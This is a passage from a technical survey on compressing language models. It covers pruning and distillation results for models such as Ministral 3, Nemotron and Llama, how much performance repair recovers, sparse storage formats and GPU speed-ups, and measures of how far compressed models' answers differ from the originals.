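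Mistral then distils with forward KL alone. Adding the ordinary loss on the true next token made the results worse at every weighting tried. Training first uses texts of up to 16,384 tokens, then extends the limit to 262,144. The next cut starts from the model as it was before this extension. The 24-billion-parameter model remains the teacher throughout pre-training.

Mistral's students trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, not counting the training of their 24-billion-parameter parent. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The 3-billion-parameter student scores 60.1 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, while the slightly larger Qwen3 4B scores 40.5. Qwen3 4B leads by 75.9 to 73.5 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

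### Why distil, and why cut in stages

Muralidharan and colleagues cut Nemotron-4, a 15-billion-parameter decoder, to 8 and 4 billion parameters and retrained each student on 94 billion tokens. An older NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 3.8 trillion tokens, 40 times as many, but scored 54.7 on MMLU against 63.8 for the pruned model of the same size. The saving for a whole family of models is much smaller because the largest one still has to be trained. For the 15B, 8B and 4B models together, the researchers estimate that pruning reduces compute by a factor of 1.8. Including the compute for running the teacher, which they omit, would lower the factor only to about 1.77.

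They also compared four ways to obtain the 4-billion-parameter model. The distillation runs used fewer tokens to make up for the teacher's computation. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

| Start and training | Tokens (billions) | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ordinary training | 150 | 46.2 | 24.4 |
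| Cut from 15B, ordinary training | 150 | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Cut from 15B, distillation | 100 | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Cut from 15B to 8B, then to 4B, distillation | 100 | 52.0 | 42.5 |

On HellaSwag, most of the gain came from starting with the teacher's weights. On MMLU, those weights helped only when distillation replaced ordinary training. Cutting in two steps added another 4.6 points. The researchers suspect that removing 73% of the network at once destroys abilities that two smaller cuts preserve. But the comparison seems to leave out the compute used to retrain the 8-billion-parameter model, so the second step is worthwhile mainly for a developer who wants both sizes.

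A model's quality immediately after cutting poorly predicts its quality after repair. When Muralidharan and colleagues cut the 15B model to about 8B, removing both layers and width initially gave a lower loss than removing width alone. After 0.8 billion tokens of retraining, removing width alone gave the lower loss. They therefore retrain every promising candidate on 1.8 billion tokens before choosing one.

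*Nemotron-H* (2025) gives a more extreme example, though its cut was much milder. NVIDIA wanted to run a 56-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 32 GiB of memory. At four bits per weight, the model alone took 29.5 GiB. NVIDIA had already replaced most of the usual attention blocks with Mamba-2 blocks, which keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of storing keys and values for every token. The researchers generated about 400 smaller designs that fitted into memory and ranked them partly by how often their top prediction matched the original's. They distilled the best three on 7 billion tokens each.

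One of these three solved 19.5% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems after the cut, while another solved 67.9%. After the short distillation, the first solved 90.5% and the second 89.2%, compared with 91.4% for the original. NVIDIA's final design has 47 billion parameters and was distilled on 63 billion tokens, about 300 times fewer than training from scratch. It scores 83.6 on MMLU (the original scores 84.2), 93.3 on GSM8K (93.7) and 57.4 on MATH (59.4), and runs about 1.2 times as fast on long texts. A model can therefore be cut by 16% with little loss of accuracy if the developer can repair it with tens of billions of tokens of distillation.

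### What Ministral 3 kept and lost

Mistral cut much deeper, and the results vary widely with the kind of ability.

| Test | Content | 24B teacher | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA | recall of facts | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MATH | mathematics problems | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MBPP | short Python programs | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
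| MMMU | exam questions with images | 59.1 | 59.9 | 55.1 | 52.4 |
| MathVista | mathematics with images | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

The smallest student has an eighth of its teacher's parameters. It keeps 87% of the teacher's MMLU score, 75% of its TriviaQA score and 45% of its MathVista score, but scores higher than the teacher on MATH. Factual recall declines at every step. Scores on Natural Questions, a second test of factual recall, follow the same pattern, falling from 34.4 for the teacher to 21.9 for the smallest student. One would expect this decline if facts take up parameters and a small network cannot store all of them.

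The MATH scores don't show that pruning preserves or improves mathematical ability, because the students trained on much more text and Mistral didn't report what the 24-billion-parameter model would score after training on the same text. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut Mistral NeMo from 12 to 8 billion parameters. Their student also beat its teacher on GSM8K (58.5 against 55.7) and on a programming test (36.2 against 23.8), which they thought was probably due to the training data.

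Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Post-Training Probability Manifold Correction via Structured SVD Pruning and Self-Referential Distillation*, ran the missing control on a small scale by also training the uncut model. They removed 15% of the feed-forward parameters from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained it on a mixture of its own earlier predictions and real text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 35.9 before the cut to 21.1 after the repair. The same training lowered the uncut model's perplexity to 21.8, so nearly all of the improvement came from the additional training.

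Comparing the Ministral students with one another is fairer, since all three went through the same procedure. From the 14B to the 3B model, scores on MATH and MMLU both fall by 11%, on TriviaQA by 21% and on MathVista by 47%. So mathematics does get worse as the model shrinks, though less than factual recall. But the models still differ in more than size, because the smaller students were made from the larger ones and had more rounds of training.

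The collapse on MathVista is harder to explain. Mistral copied the teacher's image encoder unchanged into every student, so the loss must arise in the language model or in the newly trained layer that connects it to the encoder. A general loss of image understanding seems unlikely, since the MMMU score falls by only 11% from the teacher to the smallest student.

The 3B model was also more fragile in later training. When Mistral fine-tuned it on written reasoning, it became verbose and repetitive, and some of its answers never ended. Distilling from the logits of a larger reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2, reduced the problem.

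### Fewer layers or narrower layers

Ministral 3 was made by cutting both layers and dimensions, so we can't tell from its results which cut does more harm. Sreenivas and colleagues made two 4.5-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They removed 16 of the 32 layers from one. In the other, they kept every layer but reduced the width from 4,096 to 3,072 and the feed-forward blocks from 14,336 units to 9,216. They then trained both by distillation on 94 billion tokens.

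| Measure | Original 8B | Half the layers | Narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| GSM8K after instruction tuning | 83.8 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| MBPP after instruction tuning | 72.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 |
| Speed | 1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The two versions score almost the same on MMLU, but the one with fewer layers lost two thirds of its arithmetic score. Instruction tuning, which began with a round of mathematics and code, reduced the gap between them on GSM8K from 24 points to 9, so comparing base models can exaggerate the lasting damage from removing layers. The version with fewer layers is also much faster. Sanh and colleagues removed layers from BERT instead of narrowing it for the same reason.

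The choice of layers mattered here too. Removing the 16 layers with the lowest individual scores gave a lower loss than removing a continuous block. But the model then scored 50% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, which is no better than guessing. With layers 16 to 31 removed as a block, it scored 59.5%, and the advantage persisted during distillation.

Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (*Efficient Hybrid Language Model Compression through Group-Aware SSM Pruning*, 2025) found the same trade-off when they halved the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H. They removed between 4 and 26 of its 52 blocks and distilled each version on 126 billion tokens. Scores on knowledge tests hardly changed, but mathematics and code scores dropped sharply once fewer than 44 blocks remained. Their final model therefore keeps all 52 blocks and is narrower throughout. After 380 billion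 tokens of distillation, it averaged 64.5 on 16 tests, compared with 66.7 for the original, and ran about 1.4 times as fast.

That average leaves out long documents. After instruction tuning and training on long texts, the halved model kept 94% of the original's score on RULER, a long-context test, at 16,384 tokens but only 78% at 131,072. The researchers did the long-text training without a teacher and plan to try distillation for that stage.

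Width cuts also preserved performance better than layer cuts in vision-language and robot-control models. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 65.6% for width cuts and 52.7% for layer cuts on AI2D, which asks questions about diagrams. In *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026), robot-control models that had lost layers failed every task before repair, while one with a 45% width cut still succeeded 54.4% of the time. The paper's explanation is that removing a layer eliminates everything it computed, whereas a narrower layer keeps its most useful heads and dimensions. The models with layer cuts were again faster, running at 1.31 to 1.66 times the original speed, compared with 1.14 to 1.18 times for width cuts.

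### Repairing a model on one GPU

Few developers can pay for 94 billion tokens of distillation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a pruned model's lost performance a developer can recover with a single 80 GB GPU. They removed the quarter of a model's layers with the lowest Block Influence and had the original model answer about 90,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned the pruned model on these answers with QLoRA, which stores the existing weights in four bits and trains only small added matrices.

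Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its score on seven classification tests but only 63% on four tests that require written answers. Three other models kept between 80% and 86% on classification and between 42% and 47% on written answers. Counting only the score above chance, Llama kept about 84% on classification, so the gap is somewhat smaller but still wide. On the written tests, Llama kept 76% of its score on GSM8K, 75% on summarising news articles, and 63% and 39% on two programming tests.

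Classification tests can be misleading about the effect of removing layers. Llama without the last quarter of its layers also kept about 90% of its classification score, but it kept only 37% of its score on written answers and almost none of its summarisation score. As in Fan and colleagues' tests, a decoder needs its last layers to write text, although a BERT classifier can do without them.

The researchers then made the task easier. They trained all the weights of the cut models on about 54,000 solutions that the uncut models had written for GSM8K's training problems, and tested the cut models on new problems of the same kind.

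| Model | Uncut | Before training | Best after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |

After cutting, Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% for the uncut model, but more than half of its training solutions were wrong. For Qwen, 94% of the training solutions were correct, so poor examples can't explain its 24-point loss.

Cutting width does not reliably prevent this problem when the repair budget is small. *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (2026) describes a "reasoning collapse" both in models with fewer layers and in models with narrower layers, even though the repaired models had excellent scores on general tests.

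### Tests of arithmetic and brackets

Small errors add up over a long solution, so a pruned model might be able to do each step and still fail to solve the whole problem. To check this, Shrestha and colleagues used questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?", and counted how often the model gave the correct digit the highest probability. They also wrote 200 Python expressions that each lacked one closing bracket and asked the model to supply it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5 7B.

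| Test | Uncut | A quarter of the layers removed | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, one digit | 96 | 37 | 74 |
| Arithmetic, free answer | 80 | 22 | 59 |
| Closing bracket | 85 | 40 | 49.5 |

The model lost accuracy even when it had to produce only one token, so accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. The bracket result is worse than it looks because a random choice among the three kinds of closing bracket would be right a third of the time.

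In longer answers, such slips can ruin an otherwise sound solution. One pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens, each laying six eggs a day, but then gave the daily total as 364 instead of 192.

Most of the additional failures on GSM8K were errors of logic, although calculation errors rose by a larger factor. The researchers had another language model sort 100 wrong answers from the uncut Qwen and 100 from the repaired one. Pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23, while errors of logic went from 67 to 66. But the repaired model got about 71% of all problems wrong, compared with 11% for the uncut one. For every 100 problems, it therefore made roughly 16 pure calculation errors instead of 1 or 2, and 47 errors of logic instead of 7.

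### Whether more training closes the gap

Using ten times as many training answers helped with some tasks and harmed others. The repaired Qwen's GSM8K score rose from 33% to 54% of the uncut model's. It got worse at summarisation and at one of the programming tests, so its average on written tasks rose only from 46.8% to 48.0%. Reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K figure from 33% to 42%.

Shrestha and colleagues also examined the Llama model from which NVIDIA had removed half the layers. The cut had reduced its accuracy on the one-digit arithmetic test from 58% to 13%, and accuracy did not recover after 94 billion tokens of distillation and the researchers' own fine-tuning. On GSM8K the model scored 23.9%, about half the original's score. They present this only as suggestive evidence, because NVIDIA removed twice as large a share of the layers as they did, chose them differently and used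 other data. The public version also lacks NVIDIA's later training in mathematics, code and instruction following. With that training, the same shallow model reached the 71.1% reported by Sreenivas and colleagues, so the damage is at least partly repairable, though the repair required far more than one GPU.

On-policy distillation recovers more performance when training is limited, because the cut model trains on its own faulty answers. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In a test before repair, 84% of the cut model's answers ended in a repeating loop. Their method starts with short answers and allows longer ones as the loops disappear. It restored about two thirds of the uncut model's average score on mathematics, code and open-ended questions, between 1.6 and 4.4 times as much as fine-tuning on fixed answers or ordinary distillation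 did. Training took 8.5 hours, compared with 35.9 when answers could run to 8,192 tokens from the start. The prompts have to cover what the model will be used for, since leaving out mathematics or code sharply reduced recovery in that subject.

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing layers makes correct answers less likely without erasing them. After losing four layers, the model solved 49% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, but 91% with 64 attempts at each. The uncut model solved 88% in one attempt. This supports their argument for simple arithmetic, although the uncut model would also have done better with 64 attempts. The evidence is weaker for programming, where 64 attempts raised the score on one test from 2.7% to only 20.1%, compared with the uncut model's 75%. The arithmetic scores in the previous table are consistent with correct answers being either erased or just less likely, because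 they include only the digit that the model ranks first.

On-policy training doesn't always stop the loops either. *ReCal* (2026) reports that many answers from pruned models still ran to the length limit after this training, and proposes choosing which parts to remove with the later repair in mind.

### Matching the cut to the budget and the task

With one GPU and a classification task, removing a quarter of the layers is reasonable. If the model has to write code or solve problems, two or three layers are about the limit. Shrestha and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 8B trades written answers for speed:

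| Layers removed (of 32) | Score kept on written tasks | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 1.13 |
| 6 | 70% | 1.23 |
| 8 | 63% | 1.30 |

Losing a fifth of the score for 13% more speed is a poor trade-off for most uses. On-policy distillation may improve that trade-off, but a developer should first try a smaller model that others have already repaired or trained. Mistral, for example, publishes the weights of all the Ministral 3 models under a licence that allows commercial use.

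With tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, a developer can halve a model's size, and narrowing the layers is the safer choice for reasoning. Removing layers makes sense when speed matters more and the budget also covers later training in mathematics and code. If the model only has to fit a particular graphics card, a cut of 10–20% like Nemotron-H's loses very little. Staged cuts to an eighth of the original size have worked with a trillion tokens or more. Even then, the smallest model had lost many facts, so it is better suited to applications that supply facts in the prompt than to those that rely on its recall.

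## Measuring what is saved in time and memory

Hugging Face describes DistilBERT as "60% faster" than BERT, meaning that it does about 60% more work in the same time. Sanh and colleagues ran both models over the STS-B development set on an Intel Xeon CPU, one sentence pair at a time. BERT took 668 seconds and DistilBERT took 410. DistilBERT was therefore 1.63 times as fast (668 / 410) and took 39% less time, not 60% less.

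On an iPhone 7 Plus, DistilBERT answered questions "71% faster" than BERT-base, excluding tokenization. Sanh and colleagues give no times for this test. If the percentage is an increase in speed, DistilBERT took 42% less time. If it is a reduction in time, DistilBERT was 3.4 times as fast, which is implausible for a model with half the layers.

### Half the layers, two different speed-ups

Sun and colleagues timed their patient students on a Titan RTX GPU, using 105,000 examples from QNLI in batches of 128.

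| Student | Test | BERT-base | Student | Times as fast | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 6 layers | CPU, one example at a time | 668 s | 410 s | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| Patient student, 6 layers | GPU, batches of 128 | 101.9 s | 52.5 s | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| Patient student, 3 layers | GPU, batches of 128 | 101.9 s | 27.4 s | 3.73 | 2.40 |

The patient students gained more speed than their size suggests because they keep the full embedding table. Every model listed here has that table's 24 million parameters, so a student with a quarter of the layers still has 42% of the parameters. But the embedding table adds almost no running time, since the software only looks up one row for each token.

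The GPU times rise almost exactly linearly with the number of layers, at 8.2 seconds per layer plus 3.1 seconds for everything else. The same calculation for the CPU test gives 43 seconds per layer plus 152 seconds for everything else. Removing layers doesn't reduce those 152 seconds, which are 23% of BERT's total. Sanh and colleagues don't say what they consist of, but some of that time probably goes to work that the software does once per call, which a batch of 128 examples would share. The tests also used different processors, so they can't separate the effects of batch size and hardware on the gap.

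Batching also makes the average time per example shorter than the wait for any one answer. On the GPU, BERT processed about 1,030 examples per second (throughput), but no answer was ready until its whole batch finished, which took 0.12 seconds (latency). Throughput matters to a company classifying a million stored documents, while latency matters to a user waiting for one answer.

### Why zeros may save no time

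Unlike a model with fewer layers, a sparse model saves no time or memory on ordinary software, which stores each zero in the same 16 bits as any other weight and still multiplies by it. To get savings, a program has to store only the nonzero weights and their positions, and skip the zeros.

GPUs are badly suited to sparse computation when the values it needs are scattered in memory. Most of their arithmetic capacity is in tensor cores, which multiply small dense blocks of numbers. GPUs also fetch memory in chunks of 128 bytes, so a program that needs scattered values uses only part of each chunk. Working out the positions of those values takes further time on the GPU's slower general-purpose cores.

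*Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) replaced a layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a low-rank matrix plus a sparse matrix in which 95% of the entries were zero. With PyTorch's standard routine for scattered weights, the replacement ran far slower than the dense layer. Grouping the nonzero weights into 16 × 16 blocks made it faster than the dense layer only after the researchers wrote their own kernel (a GPU program for one operation).

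### How much memory the positions take

Suppose pruning removes half of a matrix's 16-bit weights. The remaining values take an average of 8 bits per original weight, and a bitmask marking which weights remain adds 1 bit per original weight. The matrix therefore takes 9/16 of its original memory, or about 56%.

The 2:4 pattern also takes 9/16 of the dense storage. Each group of four keeps two 16-bit values, and each value needs 2 bits to record which of the four positions it came from, so a group takes 36 bits instead of 64.

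Other formats take more space. Macko and Boža (2025), in *MACKO*, give formulas from which the following figures for 50% sparsity come:

| How the format records positions | Bits per original weight |
|---|---|
| Dense matrix, no positions | 16 |
| Column number of each surviving weight, 32 bits | 24 |
| Column number of each surviving weight, 16 bits | 16 |
| Distance from the previous surviving weight, 4 bits (MACKO) | 10 |
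| Bitmask | 9 |

A matrix that is half zeros takes as much memory as the dense one if its column numbers are stored in 16 bits. MACKO's format is slightly larger than a bitmask but easier for a GPU to read in order.

The weights of whole models shrink to close to 9/16 of their dense size. *SparseForge* (2026) reports that a 2:4 version of LLaMA-2-7B takes 7.31 GB instead of 12.55, or 58%. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) reports 9.3 GiB instead of 15.0, or 62%, for Llama 3.1 8B. The embedding table and the output layer stay dense, and they are larger in Llama 3.1 because its vocabulary is four times the size of LLaMA-2's.

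Sparsity saves a smaller share of memory when the weights use fewer bits, because the positions of the kept values still take the same space. A 2:4 matrix takes 5/8 as much memory as a dense matrix when both use 8-bit values, and 3/4 as much when both use 4-bit values.

### From one matrix to the whole model

Sparse weights speed up only the multiplications by weight matrices. If these multiplications take 70% of the running time and become 1.6 times as fast, the new running time is 0.30 + 0.70 / 1.6 = 0.74 of the old one, so the whole model runs 1.36 times as fast. Even if the multiplications took no time, the model would run only 3.3 times as fast.

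In early GPU tests of 2:4 sparsity, single matrices sped up more than a whole model did. Frantar and Alistarh timed single matrices from OPT-175B on inputs of 2,048 tokens and found them 1.54 to 1.79 times as fast as dense ones. They didn't time a whole model on a GPU. On an A6000 GPU, matrices from LLaMA-65B ran about 1.6 times as fast with the 2:4 pattern, but the whole of LLaMA-7B, pruned with Wanda, ran only 1.24 times as fast, taking 251 milliseconds instead of 312. If the smaller model's matrices also ran 1.6 times as fast, they took up only about half of the dense model's running time.

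Unstructured sparsity did better on a CPU. Frantar and Alistarh ran OPT-2.7B on 400 tokens at once, using an 18-core Intel processor and DeepSparse, software written for sparse networks.

| Sparsity | Times as fast, whole model | Limit if time fell with the number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.57 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 2.16 | 2.50 |

This processor has no tensor cores, so a program that skips zeros sacrifices less speed than it would on a GPU. The dense model ran in the same software, which was already 1.5 times as fast as a standard alternative, so a slow baseline doesn't explain the gain.

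### Reading a prompt and generating text

Macko and Boža count operations per byte to show why memory traffic limits generation for a single user. To generate one token, the chip fetches each 16-bit weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte. An RTX 4090 can do about 80 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle. With a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the chip uses each fetched weight for all of them, which raises the count to roughly 2,000 operations per byte and makes arithmetic the limit.

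Storing the weights compactly therefore helps during generation, even if the chip still multiplies by the zeros. *Flash-LLM* (2023) fetches a sparse matrix in compact form, fills the zeros back in on the chip, and uses the ordinary dense tensor cores. This can't speed up the processing of a long prompt, because the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

Faster prompt reading requires hardware that skips zeros. NVIDIA's GPUs have done this since the Ampere generation of 2020, but only for fixed patterns such as 2:4. Their sparse tensor cores use the stored positions to select the matching inputs and skip the other multiplications, which at most doubles the speed. *Compression Trinity* notes that arithmetic speed grew more than memory bandwidth from the A100 to the H100, so memory limits more of the work on the newer chip.

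### Unstructured sparsity on current GPUs

At 50% sparsity, Macko and Boža's kernel multiplied a matrix by a single vector 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as the dense routine on consumer GPUs. The whole LLaMA-2-7B model, pruned with Wanda, ran 1.5 times as fast and took two thirds of the memory. For a home user, the memory saving may matter more than the speed. LLaMA-2-13B needs about 26 GB at 16 bits and doesn't fit on a 24 GB card, but it would fit at two thirds of that size. The kernel handles one vector at a time, so it suits a single user but not a busy server.

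Data-centre GPUs are harder to speed up this way because their memory is faster, which leaves less time to decode the positions of the surviving weights. In *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this on the H100 with a format that fits most surviving weights into the 2:4 pattern. Where a group of four has more than two, the format moves the surplus into empty slots elsewhere and records the move. About 18% of the surviving weights are moved, and fewer than 1% need separate treatment.

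For batches of 16 and 32, Lu and colleagues report the first kernel to run faster than dense multiplication at 50% sparsity on a GPU with this kind of memory. With it, OPT-30B generated up to 41% more text per second than with Flash-LLM and 26% more than with SpInfer, another sparse system. But the kernels in those two systems were slower than dense multiplication, so these percentages don't measure the speedup from pruning. Peak memory was 21% lower than for the dense model. That is about half the reduction expected from the weights alone, partly because peak memory also includes the key-value cache. On long prompts, the new kernel was slower than the dense one.

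### 2:4 sparsity against fewer bits

Developers can also make a model smaller and faster by storing its weights in fewer bits, which usually takes less effort than pruning and retraining. Qin compared the two options on one H100, using vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The sparse model was Sparse-Llama, a 2:4 version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had retrained on 13 billion tokens. The lower-precision option used FP8, an 8-bit number format, for both the weights and the vectors they multiply.

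| Version | Weights (GiB) | Prompt tokens per second | Generated per second, one user | Generated per second, 64 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 15.0 | 41,400 | 136 | 6,424 |
| 2:4, 16-bit | 9.3 | 40,700 | 115 | 6,477 |
| Dense, FP8 | 8.5 | 58,900 | 198 | 8,556 |
| 2:4, FP8 | 6.1 | 74,600 | 234 | 9,914 |

At 16 bits, the sparse model saved memory but no time, and for a single user it was 15% slower. The dense FP8 model was smaller and faster. Sparsity increased speed only when added to FP8, where it raised prompt speed by 27% and generation speed by 16–18%. After the long retraining, the four versions did not differ significantly on GSM8K, but without it, 2:4 pruning lowered the FP8 model's score from 55% to 3%.

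*SparseForge* reports a better result for 16-bit weights. On an H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, its 2:4 version of LLaMA-2-7B generated 101 to 109 tokens per second, 1.40 to 1.44 times as fast as the dense model, which generated 72 to 75. But Qin's dense model, which is slightly larger, generated 136 per second. The tests used different software and settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a slow dense baseline could explain part of the gain.

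The speedup from sparsity also depends on the chip. In Qin's tests of single matrices with 16 or 128 input vectors, 16-bit 2:4 sparse multiplication was typically 1.72 times as fast as dense multiplication on an L40S but slower than dense on an H100, at 0.77 times the speed.

For the same memory, storing weights in fewer bits also does less damage than removing some of them. For normally distributed weights, removing the two smallest in every four leaves a relative error of 36%, however precisely the other two are stored. Rounding all four to 8 bits leaves an error of 0.6%, and each further bit removed roughly doubles it. Qin found that the two methods come closest at about 3 bits per weight. Even at that size, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 23.0 with 2:4 sparsity and 4-bit values, compared with 12.4 for dense 3-bit weights. Frantar and Alistarh found the opposite for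 OPT models with at least 2.7 billion parameters, but those models are older and the zeros could fall anywhere in them.

For single-user generation, 4-bit weights are the baseline against which other methods should be judged. In Chen's measurements on an L4, they made a 7-billion-parameter model 3.6 times as fast with the better of two software packages, while the sparse models above ran at most 1.5 times as fast. It therefore makes sense to reduce precision first and consider 2:4 sparsity only when the hardware supports no lower precision that keeps enough accuracy.

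Support for 2:4 sparsity has become less certain too. The vLLM project removed it in March 2026 because few people used it. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, sparse 4-bit arithmetic requires a different pattern, which divides every eight weights into four adjacent pairs and keeps two of the pairs. Matrices in this pattern run 1.4 times as fast as dense 4-bit ones, but a model retrained for 2:4 can't use it. Qin converted Sparse-Llama to the new pattern, which discarded a third of its remaining weights and ruined the model.

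*SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2:4 hardware for a milder pattern that removes only two weights in every eight. In tests on Qwen3, this preserved reasoning far better than 2:4 pruning. The method covers the eight positions with three overlapping groups of four and assigns each remaining weight to one group, so that no group has more than two. The hardware then processes 12 positions instead of 8 at up to twice the speed, so the maximum speedup is 2 / 1.5 = 1.33. Qwen2.5-7B reached that speedup on an A100 with 8-bit numbers and long inputs. The memory saving is tiny, because six 8-bit values with their positions take 60 bits instead of 64. Generation for a single user would therefore gain little.

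### What to ask of a speed claim

Shao and colleagues also measured a 2:4 speed-up of more than 6 on a B200, although skipping half the multiplications can at most double the speed. The dense 8-bit routine for that chip was not yet well optimised, so everything looked fast beside it. Anyone who reports a speed-up should therefore provide:

- both times in seconds, or both rates in tokens per second, for the whole model
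- the processor, the software version and the number format
- the batch size and the lengths of prompt and answer, with separate times for reading and generating
- the wait for one user as well as the total output
- peak memory in use, including the key-value cache
- the fastest dense version on the same machine, including one with fewer bits, and a smaller dense model of similar accuracy
- the accuracy of the exact version that was timed.

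Qin timed each operation by averaging 100 runs after 20 warm-up runs. For the generation tests, Qin also cleared the GPU's cache before every run, because a matrix left there by the previous run would load faster than it does in real use.

Running a sparse model's weights with dense software shows where the gain comes from. When Qin did this with the FP8 version of Sparse-Llama, the speed-up disappeared and the GSM8K score stayed the same.

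## What the compressed model loses or changes

A compressed model can be about as accurate as the original and still give different answers. Suppose a teacher is right on 90% of the questions in a two-way task and its student on 88%. They agree on 98% of questions if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, but on only 78% if they never miss the same question. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 80%, so agreement in the low eighties is little evidence that the student has copied its teacher.

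### Counting changed answers

Fidelity can mean matching the original model's answers or matching its probabilities. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, call these label loyalty and probability loyalty in tests of compressed BERT models. For decoders, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, count flips, answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. They leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these would raise their counts on multiple-choice tests by 20–40%.

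The researchers first tested six ways of storing weights in fewer bits. Accuracy on seven tasks changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Pruning a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a similar effect. As they removed more of its last layers, or more of its weights with Wanda, MMLU accuracy barely changed at first while the number of flips rose steadily.

Gains and losses nearly cancel because models choose their wrong answers by smaller margins, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of them. This offsets the fact that a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to another wrong one. On MMLU, the top option of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when it was right, but by only 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At these rates, a model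 that started with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change 53 wrong ones. If half of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, although almost 6% of all answers would have switched between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when a model's real task closely matches the benchmark. But in two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, models with many flips did clearly worse than the originals. Perplexity can also hide changes, because a lower probability for one token can cancel a higher probability for another.

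For text generation, the equivalent of a flip is a change in the most probable next token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured such changes in 802 altered copies of 19 models, including copies with pruned weights or missing layers. Original and copy read the same text, and at each position Felicio computed the total variation between their distributions p and q:

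TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the copy gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.1. The average total variation over a text is close to the share of positions where the top token changes. The median ratio of that share to the average total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore means that the top token changes at about five positions in every hundred. If changes at different positions were independent, the copy would reproduce the first 20 tokens of an answer only about a third of the time.

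KL divergence is harder to interpret than total variation. For small shifts in the logits, it grows with the square of the shift, so four times the KL divergence means only about twice as many changed tokens. The factor for converting KL divergence to changed tokens also varied fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared compressed models across different models and texts, the one with the lower KL divergence had changed more tokens in 11% of cases, compared with 1% when using total variation. The rule worked less well on code for two models in a later test. It also doesn't measure how much each change matters, since one changed token may be a harmless synonym and another a wrong digit.

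### Students that could copy the teacher but don't

A student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle copy it perfectly, since it could have the same weights. When Stanton and colleagues tested this with a small network that recognised handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of test images. With a 56-layer network and photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added many synthetic images.

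The extra images made the student match its teacher more closely but lowered its accuracy. The student had started out more accurate than the teacher, which a perfect copy could not be. When the teacher was an average of three networks, and therefore much better than the student, matching it more closely raised the student's accuracy slightly.

Stanton and colleagues ruled out lack of capacity as the main cause of the student's disagreement with its teacher and found that training failed to reach a solution where the two matched. In a simplified test with 20-layer networks, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. They then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, the student still disagreed on many images.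 At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. This is a reason to expect a lightly pruned model to match the original more closely than a student started from random weights would, although the experiment did not involve pruning.

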